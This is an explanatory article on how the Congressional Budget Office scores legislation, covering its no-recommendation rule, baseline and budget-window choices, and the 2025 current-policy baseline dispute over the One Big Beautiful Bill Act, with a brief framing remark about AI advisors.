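# How the Congressional Budget Office scores bills: the value choices inside neutral estimates and what they mean for AI advisors

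## What the Congressional Budget Office does and why it makes no recommendations

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) is a nonpartisan agency that tells the United States Congress how proposed laws would affect the federal budget. It has about 270 staff, most of them economists and policy analysts. Its best-known product is the cost estimate, commonly called a score, which estimates how a bill would change federal spending, revenue and the deficit. CBO publishes about a thousand of these in a typical year, according to its *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* (2026). Its analysts also answer thousands of informal questions from committees that are still writing their bills, but they never tell Congress whether to pass a bill.

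That restraint is a large part of why both parties use the numbers. But anyone scoring a bill must first decide what to compare it with, how many years to count, which effects to include and what to assume about how people will respond. Two reasonable sets of decisions can give very different answers. Any advisor who informs a decision without recommending one has the same difficulty. This includes AI advisors, meaning AI systems that people use to answer questions relevant to a decision.

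### Why Congress wanted its own numbers

Before 1974 Congress had the constitutional power to tax and spend but no way of looking at the budget as a whole. It passed separate laws written by its committees, and the total was whatever those laws added up to. The president sent Congress a complete budget every year, with figures from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget staff. President Richard Nixon made this imbalance hard for Congress to accept. He would sign a spending bill and then refuse to spend the money on programs he opposed, a practice known as impoundment (Joyce, 2024, *The Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act at 50*).

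Congress responded with the Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act, which Nixon signed in July 1974. The act restricted impoundment, gave each chamber a Budget Committee, and set up a yearly budget resolution in which Congress states its own totals for spending and revenue. It also created CBO, so that Congress would no longer have to rely on the president's budget figures.

The House and Senate disagreed about what the agency they had created should do. Robert Reischauer, who helped set it up and later ran it, compared the House's idea to a manhole where Congress would drop in a bill, hear some grinding, and get back a slip of paper with the cost. The Senate wanted policy analysis as well. The disagreement delayed the choice of a first director for seven months, until the Senate's candidate, the economist Alice Rivlin, took the job in February 1975.

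### How the no-recommendation rule began

Rivlin had a vague mandate and a credibility problem. She had worked in Democratic administrations and at the Brookings Institution, a think tank that many members of Congress considered left of center. Joyce traces the rule against policy recommendations to an organizational meeting that Rivlin convened in March 1975. That December, in their report on CBO's first appropriation, House and Senate negotiators emphatically instructed the agency to follow the rule. The report, quoted in CBO's *A Profile of the Congressional Budget Office* (1990), gave the reason: "In the Legislative Branch, debate over public policy must be conducted by elected officials." Rivlin testified to Congress the following May that CBO "does not take a position for or against spending and tax proposals."

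CBO has defended its rule against making recommendations in two ways. The 1990 profile gives a mostly practical reason, that if the agency took sides, people would accuse it of bias and it would stop being useful. Today CBO gives a reason of principle, that policy choices "inevitably involve value judgments that the agency does not and should not make". Unlike the practical reason, which depends on people objecting to a partisan CBO, this one would hold even if everybody trusted the analysts completely, because it concerns who has the authority to weigh one group's interests against another's.

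Some legislative agencies do make recommendations. The 1990 profile notes that the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, did so, and that California's Legislative Analyst routinely took positions on policy. CBO makes an exception for technical matters. It has endorsed multiyear budgeting, argued for a single comprehensive budget, and advised on how to account for federal loans. It also helped define the baseline, the projection of the budget without the bill, against which analysts measure the bill. Congress wrote a number of these suggestions into a 1985 law. The profile concedes that such matters can be "quite controversial" but says that people usually regarded the advice as politically neutral. That may have been true in 1990, but by 2025 senators were openly fighting over the choice of baseline.

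CBO established its reputation through a run of estimates that annoyed presidents of both parties. It questioned the Ford administration's budget assumptions, criticized the assumptions in Jimmy Carter's energy plan, and disputed Ronald Reagan's economic forecasts. Its ten directors so far have nominally been four Democrats and six Republicans, and Joyce judges that all of them kept to Rivlin's idea of the agency.

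### How analysts make a score

The law requires CBO to estimate the cost of nearly every bill that a full committee approves. Committees usually want an estimate sooner, so analysts also give preliminary estimates of drafts and keep them confidential until the proposal is public.

Analysts start with the text of the bill as written, ignoring what its sponsors say they meant and what a later Congress might do to it. Then they find out how the program works in practice, read the research, gather government statistics, and call people who know the field, such as professors, industry groups and state officials.

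Next, analysts estimate how the bill would change the budget relative to the baseline, usually year by year. They include behavioral responses, meaning changes in what people, firms or states do because of the bill. For instance, farmers plant different crops when farm policy changes, and more people may claim a benefit when its terms improve. Most scores are conventional estimates, which include many such responses but hold the size of the economy fixed. For revenue and mandatory spending (spending set by standing law, like Social Security), analysts count the current year and the next ten, a period known as the budget window. For programs that depend on annual appropriations, they typically count five years.

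After several layers of internal review, CBO publishes the estimate and explains its basis. The main figure is a point estimate, a single number rather than a range. Hadley (2018), testifying as the agency's deputy director in *The Congressional Budget Office's Baseline Projections and Cost Estimates*, explained that Congress needs a single number because its budget rules use specific dollar amounts. Analysts aim for the middle of the likely outcomes and try to point out what is especially uncertain.

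In *Broken Budgeting*, Sarin, a law professor and former Treasury official, gives an example of how many uncertain assumptions a single estimate can depend on. In 2021 analysts had to estimate the cost of President Biden's plan for universal preschool. They had to predict which states would join and how many parents would enroll their children, and decide whether to count the extra work parents could do or the children's better prospects decades later. They estimated $109 billion over a decade. Sarin argues, without accusing anyone of sloppiness, that the assumptions are too shaky for anybody to call the figure true, and that the analysts say so themselves.

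CBO shares this work with the staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation (JCT), a committee of both chambers. JCT staff estimate changes to income, payroll, estate and excise taxes, and the law requires CBO to use their figures. CBO handles most other revenue, such as customs duties. For the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, JCT estimated the clean energy tax credits and CBO estimated the grants.

Neither body enforces anything. The House and Senate Budget Committees are Congress's official scorekeepers, and they may choose whether to use CBO's estimates. In practice, according to the 1990 profile, committees often settled scoring disputes by political compromise.

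### Why a score can decide a bill's fate

Most major bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, because it takes that many to end debate. Reconciliation, the main way around this, limits debate on a budget bill to 20 hours so that a simple majority can pass it. The House and Senate adopt a budget resolution that orders particular committees to change spending, revenue or the debt limit by stated amounts over a stated period. The committees then write the provisions, and the Budget Committees assemble them into a bill. Congressional Research Service's *The Reconciliation Process* (2026) counts 29 reconciliation bills since 1980, of which 24 became law, including the tax cuts of 2001, 2017 and 2025. Because the orders are in dollars, whether a committee has obeyed them depends on the score.

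A further hurdle is the Byrd rule, which keeps non-budgetary matter out of reconciliation. Senator Robert Byrd proposed it in 1985, complaining of 122 unrelated items in a single bill. Congressional Research Service's *The Senate’s Byrd Rule* (2025) sets out its six tests. A provision is out of order if:

- it doesn't change spending or revenue, or the terms on which the government spends or collects money;
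- it costs money while its committee is missing its target;
- it falls outside the committee's jurisdiction;
- its budgetary effects are "merely incidental" to its other purposes;
- it would raise deficits in any year beyond those the bill covers, unless the same title of the bill offsets the cost;
- it makes recommendations about Social Security.

Any senator can object to a provision on these grounds. If the presiding officer agrees, on the advice of the Senate Parliamentarian, the provision comes out of the bill unless 60 senators vote to keep it. So a tax cut that analysts expect to lose money in year eleven may need ten more votes than one they expect to break even.

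A CBO score doesn't always decide whether a provision passes a budget test, though. In 2021 the Byrd rule kept a federal minimum wage increase out of a reconciliation bill because its budgetary effects were "incidental", even though CBO had estimated that it would add tens of billions of dollars to deficits. Under a 1993 precedent, a provision can stay in such a bill without a numerical estimate if CBO can affirm that it would change spending or revenue.

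Scores also matter outside reconciliation. The Clinton administration said its health plan would reduce the deficit over ten years. CBO estimated in 1994 that the plan would increase it, and Joyce counts this among the reasons the plan failed.

Congressional drafters write bills with the budget score in mind. In *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*, Bressman and Gluck surveyed 137 of them, mainly to learn whether they used the rules by which courts interpret statutes. The drafters kept bringing up other influences, and Bressman and Gluck report that the score has "an enormous impact on statutory language". Drafters said they routinely rewrote text to bring a bill within its target. "In tax and spending programs you live and die by the score," one of them said. The survey relies on drafters' accounts of their own work, but those accounts fit what reporters saw during the passage of the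 2010 health law, when Democrats adjusted the bill each time CBO found that part of it would miss the target.

Budget rules also help to explain some peculiar laws. Westmoreland (2006), in *Standard Errors*, blames them for the design of the Medicare drug plan. The plan could cover a patient's medicines from the first dollar, then stop covering them, then cover them fully, all within the same year, which makes no medical sense.

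Gluck (2012) argues in *The “CBO Canon” and the Debate Over Tax Credits* that when a statute is ambiguous, courts should choose the reading that best fits the assumptions behind its score, because the score is public, nonpartisan and closely watched by members of Congress. If courts agreed, an analyst's working assumption could determine what a law means.

### Who sets the conventions

Scoring conventions are the standing rules that analysts follow when they score bills. They come from statute, the rules and guidelines that Congress sets for itself, and CBO's own judgment.

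Hadley testified that most of the rules are set by law. For example, the 1985 Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act requires CBO to assume that Social Security will pay all scheduled benefits even after its trust funds run out. Changing such a rule requires a new law.

Other conventions come from budget resolutions, House and Senate rules, and the reports that accompany budget laws, none of which needs the president's signature. At the time of Hadley's testimony, Congress had directed CBO to include effects on the whole economy, where practicable, in the score of any bill whose gross budgetary effects reached 0.25 percent of gross domestic product in any year.

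The analysts decide the rest, including how people will respond to a bill. CBO says Congress does not direct or influence those assumptions. When a bill would have a private or state body carry out a new activity, the analysts also judge whether that body's money belongs in the federal budget. They rely on precedent and the report of a 1967 presidential commission, and ask whether the body would use federal sovereign power, serve a governmental purpose or operate under significant federal control. In 1994 CBO concluded that the health alliances in the Clinton plan belonged in the budget. That conclusion helped those who wanted to call the plan a huge expansion of government, even though CBO had made no recommendation.

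The 1990 profile described scorekeeping as having "virtually no written rules", with committees challenging the conventions whenever the limits constrained them. Congress has since written down many of the rules. Where a rule is still unclear, CBO consults the Budget Committees.

### What makes a choice a value choice

In a hypothetical example, the federal government spends $2 billion a year replacing lead water pipes under a law that expires after year four. A bill would continue the funding through year ten. From year eleven on, the government would save $1.5 billion a year on health care and special education because fewer children had drunk contaminated water.

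| Compared with | Years counted | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The program ending after year four, as the law says | 10 | Costs $12 billion |
| The program continuing through year ten | 10 | Costs nothing |
| The program ending after year four, as the law says | 20 | Saves $3 billion |

All three scores are arithmetically correct and use the same facts about the pipes. They differ because somebody had to choose what to compare the bill with and how many years to count. Both are value choices, meaning that evidence alone does not settle which defensible method to use and that the choice favors some interests or goals over others. Counting twenty years favors the children who benefit late, while counting ten protects taxpayers against promised savings that may never arrive. The bill's supporters must find the money again if the bill is compared with a program that ends, but not if it is compared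 with one that continues.

Evidence could settle many of the hard questions about the bill. For example, two careful analysts might disagree about how many of the pipes cities would have replaced with their own money, but a good enough study should lead them to agree. No study can show that twenty is the right number of years, although evidence about how inaccurate long-range forecasts are is relevant.

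Whether a real program is scored at $12 billion or nothing could depend on when Congress established it. Hadley explained that the 1985 act makes CBO assume that certain expiring programs will continue if they cost more than $50 million a year. The rule is automatic for programs established by August 5, 1997. For newer ones, CBO consults the Budget Committees. He thought the rule made projections more accurate, because Congress often extends expiring programs, but also made some extensions look free.

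## Choosing what to compare a bill with: current law or current policy

A score is the difference between two projections of the budget, one with the bill and one without it. Analysts can base the projection with the bill on its text, but for the other they have to decide what would happen if Congress didn't pass it. That is harder when a tax cut or program is about to expire. A current-law baseline assumes that it will expire, with some exceptions set by statute, while a current-policy baseline assumes that it will continue. In 2025 CBO scored one Senate bill both ways, and the results differed by about $3.8 trillion.

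### The baseline rules in the 1985 act

Congress set the rules for CBO's usual baseline in section 257 of the Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act of 1985, which it rewrote in 1990 and amended in 1997. Under the general rule, analysts start from the laws already enacted and assume that they will operate "in the manner specified in those laws". If a tax cut is due to end on December 31, they assume that taxes will go up on January 1.

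Most of the exceptions concern spending. The best known, which Hadley described, covers large programs that expire. Before 1997, the exception applied automatically to every program above the $50 million threshold, however new, according to the amendment history in Budget Counsel's annotated edition of the law, *Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act of 1985*.

Taxes get a much narrower exception. The baseline assumes that expiring excise taxes continue at current rates if the money goes to a trust fund, as federal gasoline tax revenue goes to the highway trust fund. Congress wrote no such rule for income taxes, so an income tax cut that expires in law also expires in the baseline.

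Annual appropriations need a different rule because Congress grants the money one year at a time, so analysts have no law to follow for later years. They raise the latest amounts with inflation, using an index of private-sector wages for staff costs and a general price index for everything else. Suppose Congress holds an agency at exactly $10 billion a year while prices rise by 2 percent a year. After ten years the agency's baseline is about $12.2 billion, and its flat budget looks like a cut of $2.2 billion. People can reasonably disagree about whether it is a cut, since the agency can buy less every year but Congress never voted to reduce its funding.

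The rule that Social Security will keep paying full benefits departs furthest from the law as written. Once its trust funds run out, the program can pay only what it collects from payroll taxes and other dedicated revenue, which won't cover full benefits. But because the baseline already includes full benefits, a bill that filled the gap from general revenue would score as costing nothing, and a bill that cut benefits to what the program could afford would score as saving money.

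So the "current-law" baseline is a mixture. It assumes that expiring income tax cuts will end on schedule, but that a good deal of expiring spending will continue. In 2025, Republicans relied heavily on this mismatch to argue for a different baseline.

### A $400 billion tax cut, scored three ways

Suppose a tax cut that lowers revenue by $400 billion a year is about to expire, and Congress wants to extend it for ten years. Measured against current law, the extension costs $4 trillion, because taxes would otherwise go up. Measured against current policy, it costs nothing, because that baseline assumes the cut will continue. The choice of baseline doesn't change how much taxpayers owe or how much the Treasury borrows.

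Both answers are defensible. A family whose taxes stay the same next year will not feel that it has received a tax cut. But someone who lent money to the government based on its published projections will find that it is borrowing $4 trillion more than projected.

If Congress changes baselines partway through, the scores can leave out most of a tax cut's cost. Suppose the tax cut is new, and Congress enacts it for one year only. No baseline includes it, so it scores at $400 billion. A year later Congress extends it for another year and asks for a score against current policy. That score is zero. Congress does this eight more times. The cut has now lasted ten years and cost the Treasury $4 trillion, but the ten scores total $400 billion.

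| Baseline used | Score of the first year's bill | Score of each of nine extensions | All scores added up | Revenue actually lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current law every time | $400 billion | $400 billion | $4 trillion | $4 trillion |
| Current policy every time | $4 trillion | Nothing | $4 trillion | $4 trillion |
| Current law first, then current policy | $400 billion | Nothing | $400 billion | $4 trillion |

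In the second row, analysts assume from the start that the new cut will continue, so they include all ten years of lost revenue in the first bill's score. This uses current policy consistently and counts every lost dollar once. Using current law consistently also counts every lost dollar, but splits the total between the scores of the first bill and its extensions. If Congress uses current law for the new cut and current policy for the extensions, $3.6 trillion never appears in any score.

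The baseline also matters for the Byrd rule's test on deficits beyond the window. A permanent extension of the invented tax cut passes that test against current policy but fails it against current law, because it loses $400 billion a year from year eleven on. The choice of baseline can therefore determine whether supporters need 60 votes or a simple majority.

### The 2017 tax cuts come up for renewal

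Brookings' *How low can you go* points out that the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of 2017, like the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003, had to meet the Byrd rule's test on later deficits. The 2017 act's individual tax cuts were due to end after 2025.

By then Republicans held the presidency, the House and 53 Senate seats, and they wanted to make the cuts permanent. If the bill were scored against current law, they would have had to find matching savings for later years or set another end date.

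In spring 2025, congressional Republicans drew up a budget resolution that set different limits for the two chambers' tax committees. According to Roll Call's *Current policy debate dogs budget reconciliation efforts* (2025), the House Ways and Means Committee could add up to $4.5 trillion to deficits over ten years, measured against current law, which had been CBO's statutory scoring method for 40 years. The Senate Finance Committee could add only $1.5 trillion. But Lindsey Graham, the Republican chairman of the Senate Budget Committee, set the cost of extending the 2017 provisions at zero, so the Finance Committee could use its whole allowance for new tax cuts. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, accused Senate Republicans of seeking at least $5.3 trillion in tax cuts while pretending they would cost $1.5 trillion. Some Republicans were uneasy too. Senator Bill Cassidy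 of Louisiana warned that the change might open a Pandora's box, though he voted with his party on the floor.

### Two scores for the same text

CBO published its first estimate of the Senate's One Big Beautiful Bill Act on June 28, 2025, using a baseline set by Senate Budget Committee Chairman Lindsey Graham. The notes to the Congressional Budget Office's *Cost Estimate* (2025) explain that the budget resolution let him adjust the baseline for "current tax policy". JCT staff estimated the cost of extending 26 provisions of the 2017 tax act, and analysts measured the bill against a baseline that already included those extensions. The next day, CBO published a second estimate of the same text using its own January 2025 baseline.

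| | Against current law | Against the Senate chairman's baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025–2034 | Down about $4.5 trillion | Down $829 billion |
| Spending, 2025–2034 | Down about $1.2 trillion | Down about $1.3 trillion |
| Deficits, 2025–2034 | Up nearly $3.3 trillion | Down $508 billion |
| Deficits from the tax title alone, 2025–2034 | Up nearly $3.5 trillion | Down $0.3 trillion |
| Does the tax title raise deficits after 2034? | Yes | No |

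Bloomberg Government's *Tax Bill Would Add $3.3 Trillion to US Deficits, CBO Says* (2025) reports the current-law totals. The $508 billion comes from CBO's own table, which lists a net deficit decrease of $507,621 million. The bill lost revenue even against the chairman's baseline because it included new tax cuts, such as breaks for tips and overtime pay. Its spending cuts more than offset that loss. Almost all of the $3.8 trillion difference between the two totals is the cost of keeping the 26 provisions.

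The last two rows come from a letter that CBO's director, Phillip Swagel, sent on June 29 to Jeff Merkley, the senior Democrat on the Senate Budget Committee. Merkley had asked whether the tax title would add more than $1.5 trillion to deficits over ten years and whether it would raise deficits in any later year. These questions matched two of the Byrd rule's tests. Measured against the January baseline, the answer to both in CBO's *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance, Within an Amendment* (2025) was yes. Two footnotes gave the answer to both as no under the chairman's baseline.

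Swagel said that the law requires CBO to build its own baseline under the 1985 act's assumptions, and he described the other baseline as reflecting adjustments by the chairman. He did not say which one senators should use. That is a reasonable way for a neutral agency to handle a disputed comparison. It made clear that both figures were estimates for the same text, and it also let each side quote a CBO number.

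The two estimates also shared a baseline cutoff date, which attracted much less attention. CBO and the Budget Committees had agreed to count court decisions and executive actions only through April 10, 2025. The comparison left out anything the president did by executive order after that date, such as changing a tariff.

### Who may choose the baseline

When Republicans unveiled the budget resolution in April, Graham said section 312 of the Congressional Budget Act of 1974 allowed him "to determine baseline numbers for spending and revenue", according to The Hill's *Senate budget blueprint empowers GOP chair to decide if Trump tax cuts*. Under section 312, the levels of spending and revenue used to enforce the act "shall be determined on the basis of estimates made by" the House or Senate Budget Committee.

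Legislative Procedure's *GOP Baseline Plan Is Not Going Nuclear* defends Graham's reading. It also cites section 201(b)(5), under which the Budget Committees determine "all estimates with respect to scoring points of order", and concludes that the plan broke no Senate rule. Congressional practice gives this view some support. According to Budget Counsel's *CBA (Contents)*, House members accepted the Budget Committee chairman as the authority on budget levels well before they wrote that into their rules.

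House Budget Committee Democrats' *Current policy baseline explainer* argues against using a current-policy baseline. Section 257 requires CBO to prepare a current-law baseline, and JCT starts its own estimates from that baseline. On this view, a committee chairman can't override the statute by announcing a different baseline.

The legal disagreement is about what an "estimate" includes. Section 312 determines who makes the estimates, and section 257 defines the baseline. If making an estimate includes choosing the comparison, Graham could choose it. If an estimate can only measure a bill against the baseline Congress has already defined, he could decide how much revenue a tax cut would lose but not whether the loss counted. The sentence from section 312 doesn't mention baselines, so it doesn't resolve the disagreement.

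Senators usually take such questions to the nonpartisan parliamentarian. Brookings' *What are budget baselines* reports that people who had worked with her said she had been skeptical of a current-policy baseline in reconciliation. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Parliamentarians advise, senators decide* recounts that Democrats called on her to rule against it before the April debate on the budget resolution, and that no ruling came. Graham later told the Senate that she had said the baseline was up to the Budget chairman, and that Republicans were therefore not overruling her.

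The matter reached a vote on June 30, when John Thune, the Republican majority leader, raised the objections to his own side's bill (Congressional Record, 2025). He objected first under the Byrd rule's test on deficits beyond the window, and then under its test on committee targets. On the second objection, the presiding officer, Bill Hagerty, cited section 312 and ruled that he had to rely on the Budget Committee, and that he would not find a violation unless its chairman asserted that the bill violated the Budget Act. Graham, the chairman, made no such assertion, so the objection failed. Democrats appealed both rulings and lost each appeal 53 to 47.

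By raising the objections himself, Thune put the burden of overturning the ruling on his opponents. The Congressional Research Service notes that senators need 60 votes to win an appeal over how the Byrd rule applies. With 53 seats, Republicans could comfortably defend a ruling in the bill's favor, but they would have needed seven more votes to overturn one against it. The Senate passed the bill 51–50, with the vice president breaking the tie, according to the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2025).

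### Was there a precedent?

Republicans said they were doing nothing new and cited earlier cases. In 2008 Kent Conrad, the Democratic chairman of the Budget Committee, changed the baseline to accommodate a farm bill, and his Republican predecessor accepted that a chairman had the right to do so. In 2022 Bernie Sanders, then chairman, had CBO change its scoring to accommodate Head Start, a preschool program.

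The third example, the 2012 extension of George W. Bush's tax cuts, is the closest in substance because it involved expiring income tax cuts on a similar scale. Graham said both parties had extended the cuts "using current policy". Thune said the idea came from Barack Obama's White House, where the budget official Jeffrey Zients referred to an "alternative fiscal scenario" and then explained that it was a current-policy baseline. Merkley answered that "current law was used for estimating the cost of that bill."

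Both accounts can be true. An administration may compare its own bill with whatever baseline it likes, and the Obama White House preferred current policy for the same reason Republicans did in 2025. Merkley was talking about the official score. He also pointed out that no chairman had ever used this power in reconciliation, and that the Head Start change never appeared in a reconciliation bill. Reconciliation matters here because the 2012 extension passed as an ordinary bill with support from both parties, so nobody needed a favorable baseline to get it past the Byrd rule. In the older cases, Budget chairmen adjusted baselines and Democrats found current policy convenient, but the Senate did not use a current-policy baseline to pass permanent tax cuts with a simple majority.

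### The final law and the next expiry dates

President Trump signed the bill on July 4, 2025. The Congressional Budget Office's *Cost Estimate* (2025) for the enacted law, dated July 21, projected that it would increase deficits by $3.4 trillion over ten years compared with current law. Revenue would fall by about $4.5 trillion and spending by about $1.1 trillion, and deficits would also rise after 2034. Changes made shortly before the Senate vote, which the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *The Senate OBBBA in Charts* puts at $110 billion, made the total higher than in June. Compared with current policy, the law would still reduce deficits, according to the Washington Examiner's *CBO says ‘big, beautiful bill’ will add $3.4 trillion to deficits* (2025).

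These figures leave out interest on the extra debt and any effect on the wider economy. With interest, the cost is $4.1 trillion, according to American Action Forum's *CBO estimates the fiscal impact of the One Big Beautiful Bill*.

At least one House Republican tried to restore the old comparison. Schweikert (2025), in *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1*, proposed scoring the tax title against the section 257 baseline to see whether it met its reconciliation target. The House passed the Senate's text without his change.

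The new law will raise the same question because some of its tax cuts are temporary. The American Action Forum, a center-right policy group, reports CBO's estimate that making ten of the temporary provisions permanent would add another $858 billion to deficits, for a total of about $5 trillion. If a future chairman counts those provisions as current policy, the score for extending them will be zero. As with the hypothetical one-year tax cut, the official cost would be low when the provisions were first enacted and zero when they were extended.

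The next budget resolution to pass the Senate did not address the tax baseline. The Congressional Research Service's *S.Con.Res. 33* (2026) describes the version senators adopted in April 2026, which would allow up to $140 billion in added deficits through the committees responsible for homeland security and the judiciary. Several provisions allow adjustments to budget levels, for instance when CBO updates its baseline, but none treats expiring tax cuts as current policy. This is weak evidence that senators have lost interest in the idea, since the resolution gives no instructions to the tax-writing committees and no expiring tax cuts needed to fit under a limit.

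### The case for each baseline

Mike Crapo, the Republican chairman of the Senate Finance Committee, and Russell Vought, the White House budget director, say that the ordinary rules treat taxes and spending unequally. They have a point, because renewing a large, long-established spending program is scored as costing nothing, while renewing an income tax cut is scored at full cost. On the Senate floor, Crapo complained that under current law, "if we don't raise people's taxes," then "we are causing a deficit." Thune said that without the bill, families making less than $400,000 a year would face $2.6 trillion in higher taxes.

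Current policy was probably also the better forecast. Few people in Washington expected Congress to let all of the 2017 tax cuts lapse, so a projection in which taxes jumped in January 2026 was a poor guide to what the budget would look like. A projection would be flawed in the same way if it assumed that a long-running farm program would end every time its authorization ran out.

Critics reply that the tax cuts received a lower score in 2017 because they were set to expire after 2025, so the score left out revenue lost after that. If the 2025 score leaves it out too, no score ever counts it. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which campaigns for lower deficits, calls the Senate's baseline a gimmick for this reason. The government would borrow the same amount whichever baseline Congress uses. The Senate Budget Committee's *New CBO Data Reveals Republicans' Budget Plans Explode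 the Debt and Deficit*, a release from Merkley and his fellow Democrat Ron Wyden, cites a CBO projection that a permanent extension would bring federal debt to 214 percent of GDP by 2054, compared with 166 percent under current law.

The critics' reply is persuasive about the 2017 cuts, but it doesn't remove the inequality that Crapo and Vought describe. That inequality is a good argument for one rule covering both taxes and spending, but the Senate did not adopt one. The Peter G. Peterson Foundation, another group concerned with federal debt, defines a current-policy baseline as one that assumes all policies are extended. Graham's baseline extended 26 provisions of a single tax law. During the same session, a Democratic amendment to extend enhanced health insurance credits, which were also about to expire, failed on an objection that it would exceed the Finance Committee's spending allocation.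 Whoever picks which expiring policies count as current has a great deal of power over which bills look affordable.

Even a consistent current-policy rule would favor people who already have a benefit or a tax break, because keeping it is scored as costing nothing. Supporters of a new program have to find the full amount, even if it would do more good. Under a current-law rule, both groups have to find the money, but Congress is forced to pay again for things that most voters regard as settled. Evidence can help predict which policies Congress is likely to renew, but it can't determine how much of an advantage existing policies ought to have.

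If analysts had applied a consistent current-policy rule in 2017, they would have assumed that the individual tax cuts would continue past their expiry date. The cuts would then have counted as raising deficits beyond the budget window, and Republicans would have needed either offsetting savings or 60 Senate votes to pass them in 2017.

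## Choosing how many years to count

The individual tax cuts of 2017 had an expiry date largely because of the budget window, the span of years a score covers. The score excludes costs and savings that come later. Congress has changed the length of the window several times, and drafters have learned to time bills' provisions according to when it ends.

### From one year to ten

The 1974 budget act required Congress to plan only for the fiscal year about to begin. Heniff (2015), in *Congressional Budget Resolutions*, explains that lawmakers soon wanted to use the yearly budget resolution to plan further ahead. They began covering three years with a resolution for fiscal year 1980, and the 1985 deficit control act made this a requirement.

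A one-year plan also had little power over existing law. Allen Schick, a University of Maryland professor who had helped set up the process, told the House Budget Committee (2005) that Congress could write any totals it liked into the early resolutions, but taxes and benefits continued as before unless the committees in charge of them acted. In 1980 Congress began using reconciliation to change tax and benefit laws, which Schick gives as one reason the window grew. A new tax rate or benefit formula can take years to have its full effect, and a one-year total would miss most of that effect.

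The Budget Enforcement Act of 1990 introduced the five-year window, capped annual appropriations, and required Congress to offset new tax cuts and mandatory spending. The budget resolutions for fiscal years 1996 and 1997 covered seven and six years because Congress aimed to balance the budget by 2002. A 1997 law then made five years the permanent minimum.

The first ten-year budget resolution was for fiscal year 2000, and Congress has since switched back and forth between ten years and five. Of the nine resolutions it adopted for fiscal years 2000 to 2016, four covered ten years and five covered five. Ten years nevertheless became CBO's standard for baseline projections. According to *Budget Windows, Sunsets, and Fiscal Control* (Auerbach 2004), the usual reason for counting several years is that a short window lets lawmakers push costs past its end.

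### Money now and money later

Inside the budget window, analysts add up each year's cash. Apart from special cases such as federal loans, a dollar in year ten counts as much as a dollar in year one.

Most investors would value the earlier of the two dollars more. They would compare them using present value, which converts later money into the equivalent sum today. At 3 percent interest, $100 due in ten years has a present value of about $74, because $74 invested now would grow to roughly $100 by then.

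Suppose Congress cuts taxes by $10 billion in year one and raises them by $10 billion in year ten. The score is zero, but it leaves out the interest on nine years of borrowing, which would be about $3 billion at 3 percent. The Congressional Budget Office's *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2026), written after a House hearing, describes leaving out interest as a long-standing convention. CBO could often add interest with little extra work, but the Budget Committees would have to direct the change for estimates used in budget enforcement. Counting interest through year ten would rank bills in the same order as discounting their effects at the government's borrowing rate, as long as all the effects fell within those ten years.

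Neither method would help a bill whose benefits come later. Suppose two agencies each ask for $10 billion now to replace a computer system. The first agency's new system would save $1.5 billion a year from year eleven through year thirty, while the second's would never save anything.

| | Ten-year score | Thirty years of cash | Present value at 3 percent | Present value at 7 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
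| Saves money from year eleven | Costs $10 billion | Saves $20 billion | Saves $6.6 billion | Costs $1.9 billion |
| Never saves money | Costs $10 billion | Costs $10 billion | Costs $10 billion | Costs $10 billion |

The ten-year score doesn't show the difference between a good investment and a useless one. Present value can, but somebody has to pick the interest rate, and at 7 percent even the better system loses money. Financial markets show what the government pays to borrow, but not how much less a benefit should count because it goes to someone living thirty years from now.

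### Writing a bill to fit the window

Schick testified that scoring had created "a cottage industry" on Capitol Hill and among lobbyists. Drafters phased provisions in, ended them early, or moved their costs toward one end of the window "so that CBO produces the score that you want."

The examples below are versions of a hypothetical benefit that costs $20 billion a year. Each would give people much the same benefit in the long run if Congress kept it going.

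| Version | Ten-year score | Yearly cost after the window |
|---|---|---|
| Pays in full from year one | $200 billion | $20 billion |
| Pays each year's benefit a day late, in the next fiscal year | $180 billion | $20 billion |
| Starts in year four | $140 billion | $20 billion |
| Ends after year six | $120 billion | Nothing, unless Congress renews it |
| Starts at $2 billion and grows by $2 billion a year up to $20 billion | $110 billion | $20 billion |

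The one-day delay takes $20 billion off the score but saves the government only one day's interest on each payment, about $1.6 million at 3 percent.

Schick thought these practices seriously damaged the legitimacy of the budget process, and said he had no solution. He praised CBO's integrity and professionalism but said the agency "is wrong in denying that it is a player in the process." This criticism is fair even of analysts who apply every convention honestly, because knowing where the analysts will stop counting influences what lawmakers write.

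An early end date can have a better purpose. At the same hearing, Bill Frenzel, a former Republican congressman, said that sunsets would help force Congress to review benefit programs it otherwise leaves alone. Analysts score the text as written, so a sunset meant to force a review gets the same score as one meant only to make a bill look less expensive.

### Sunsets in the 2017 and 2025 tax laws

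Many of George W. Bush's 2001 and 2003 tax cuts were due to end in 2010, which held down their stated cost. Most later became permanent, according to the Los Angeles Times (2017), though some breaks for the wealthiest taxpayers did not.

In 2017 the Republicans' budget resolution allowed their tax bill to add $1.5 trillion to deficits from 2018 to 2027, and the Byrd rule barred it from adding to deficits after that. *Republicans Chose Corporate Shareholders Over Working Families*, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a liberal think tank, lists three ways they could have met the second limit. They could have let the whole bill expire, made it pay for itself after ten years, or made some tax cuts permanent, with permanent offsets, and let the others lapse. They chose the third, making the corporate rate cut permanent and most of the individual cuts temporary.

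The final bill scored at $1.46 trillion, just under the limit. The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *Final Tax Bill Could End Up Costing $2.2 Trillion* estimates what it would have cost without its expirations and delayed tax increases:

- Continuing the individual provisions through 2026 and 2027 would have added $315 billion. That alone would have taken the bill to nearly $1.8 trillion, well over the limit.
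- Canceling a delayed rule on research spending would have added $120 billion. From 2022 the rule made companies spread their deductions for research over several years. House and Senate negotiators had moved its start date forward, which nearly doubled the savings it produced inside the window.
- Smaller items, such as a more generous deduction for medical expenses that ended after 2018, would have added $135 billion.
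- Two further tax increases on businesses, both scheduled for later years, were worth up to $155 billion if Congress never let them take effect.

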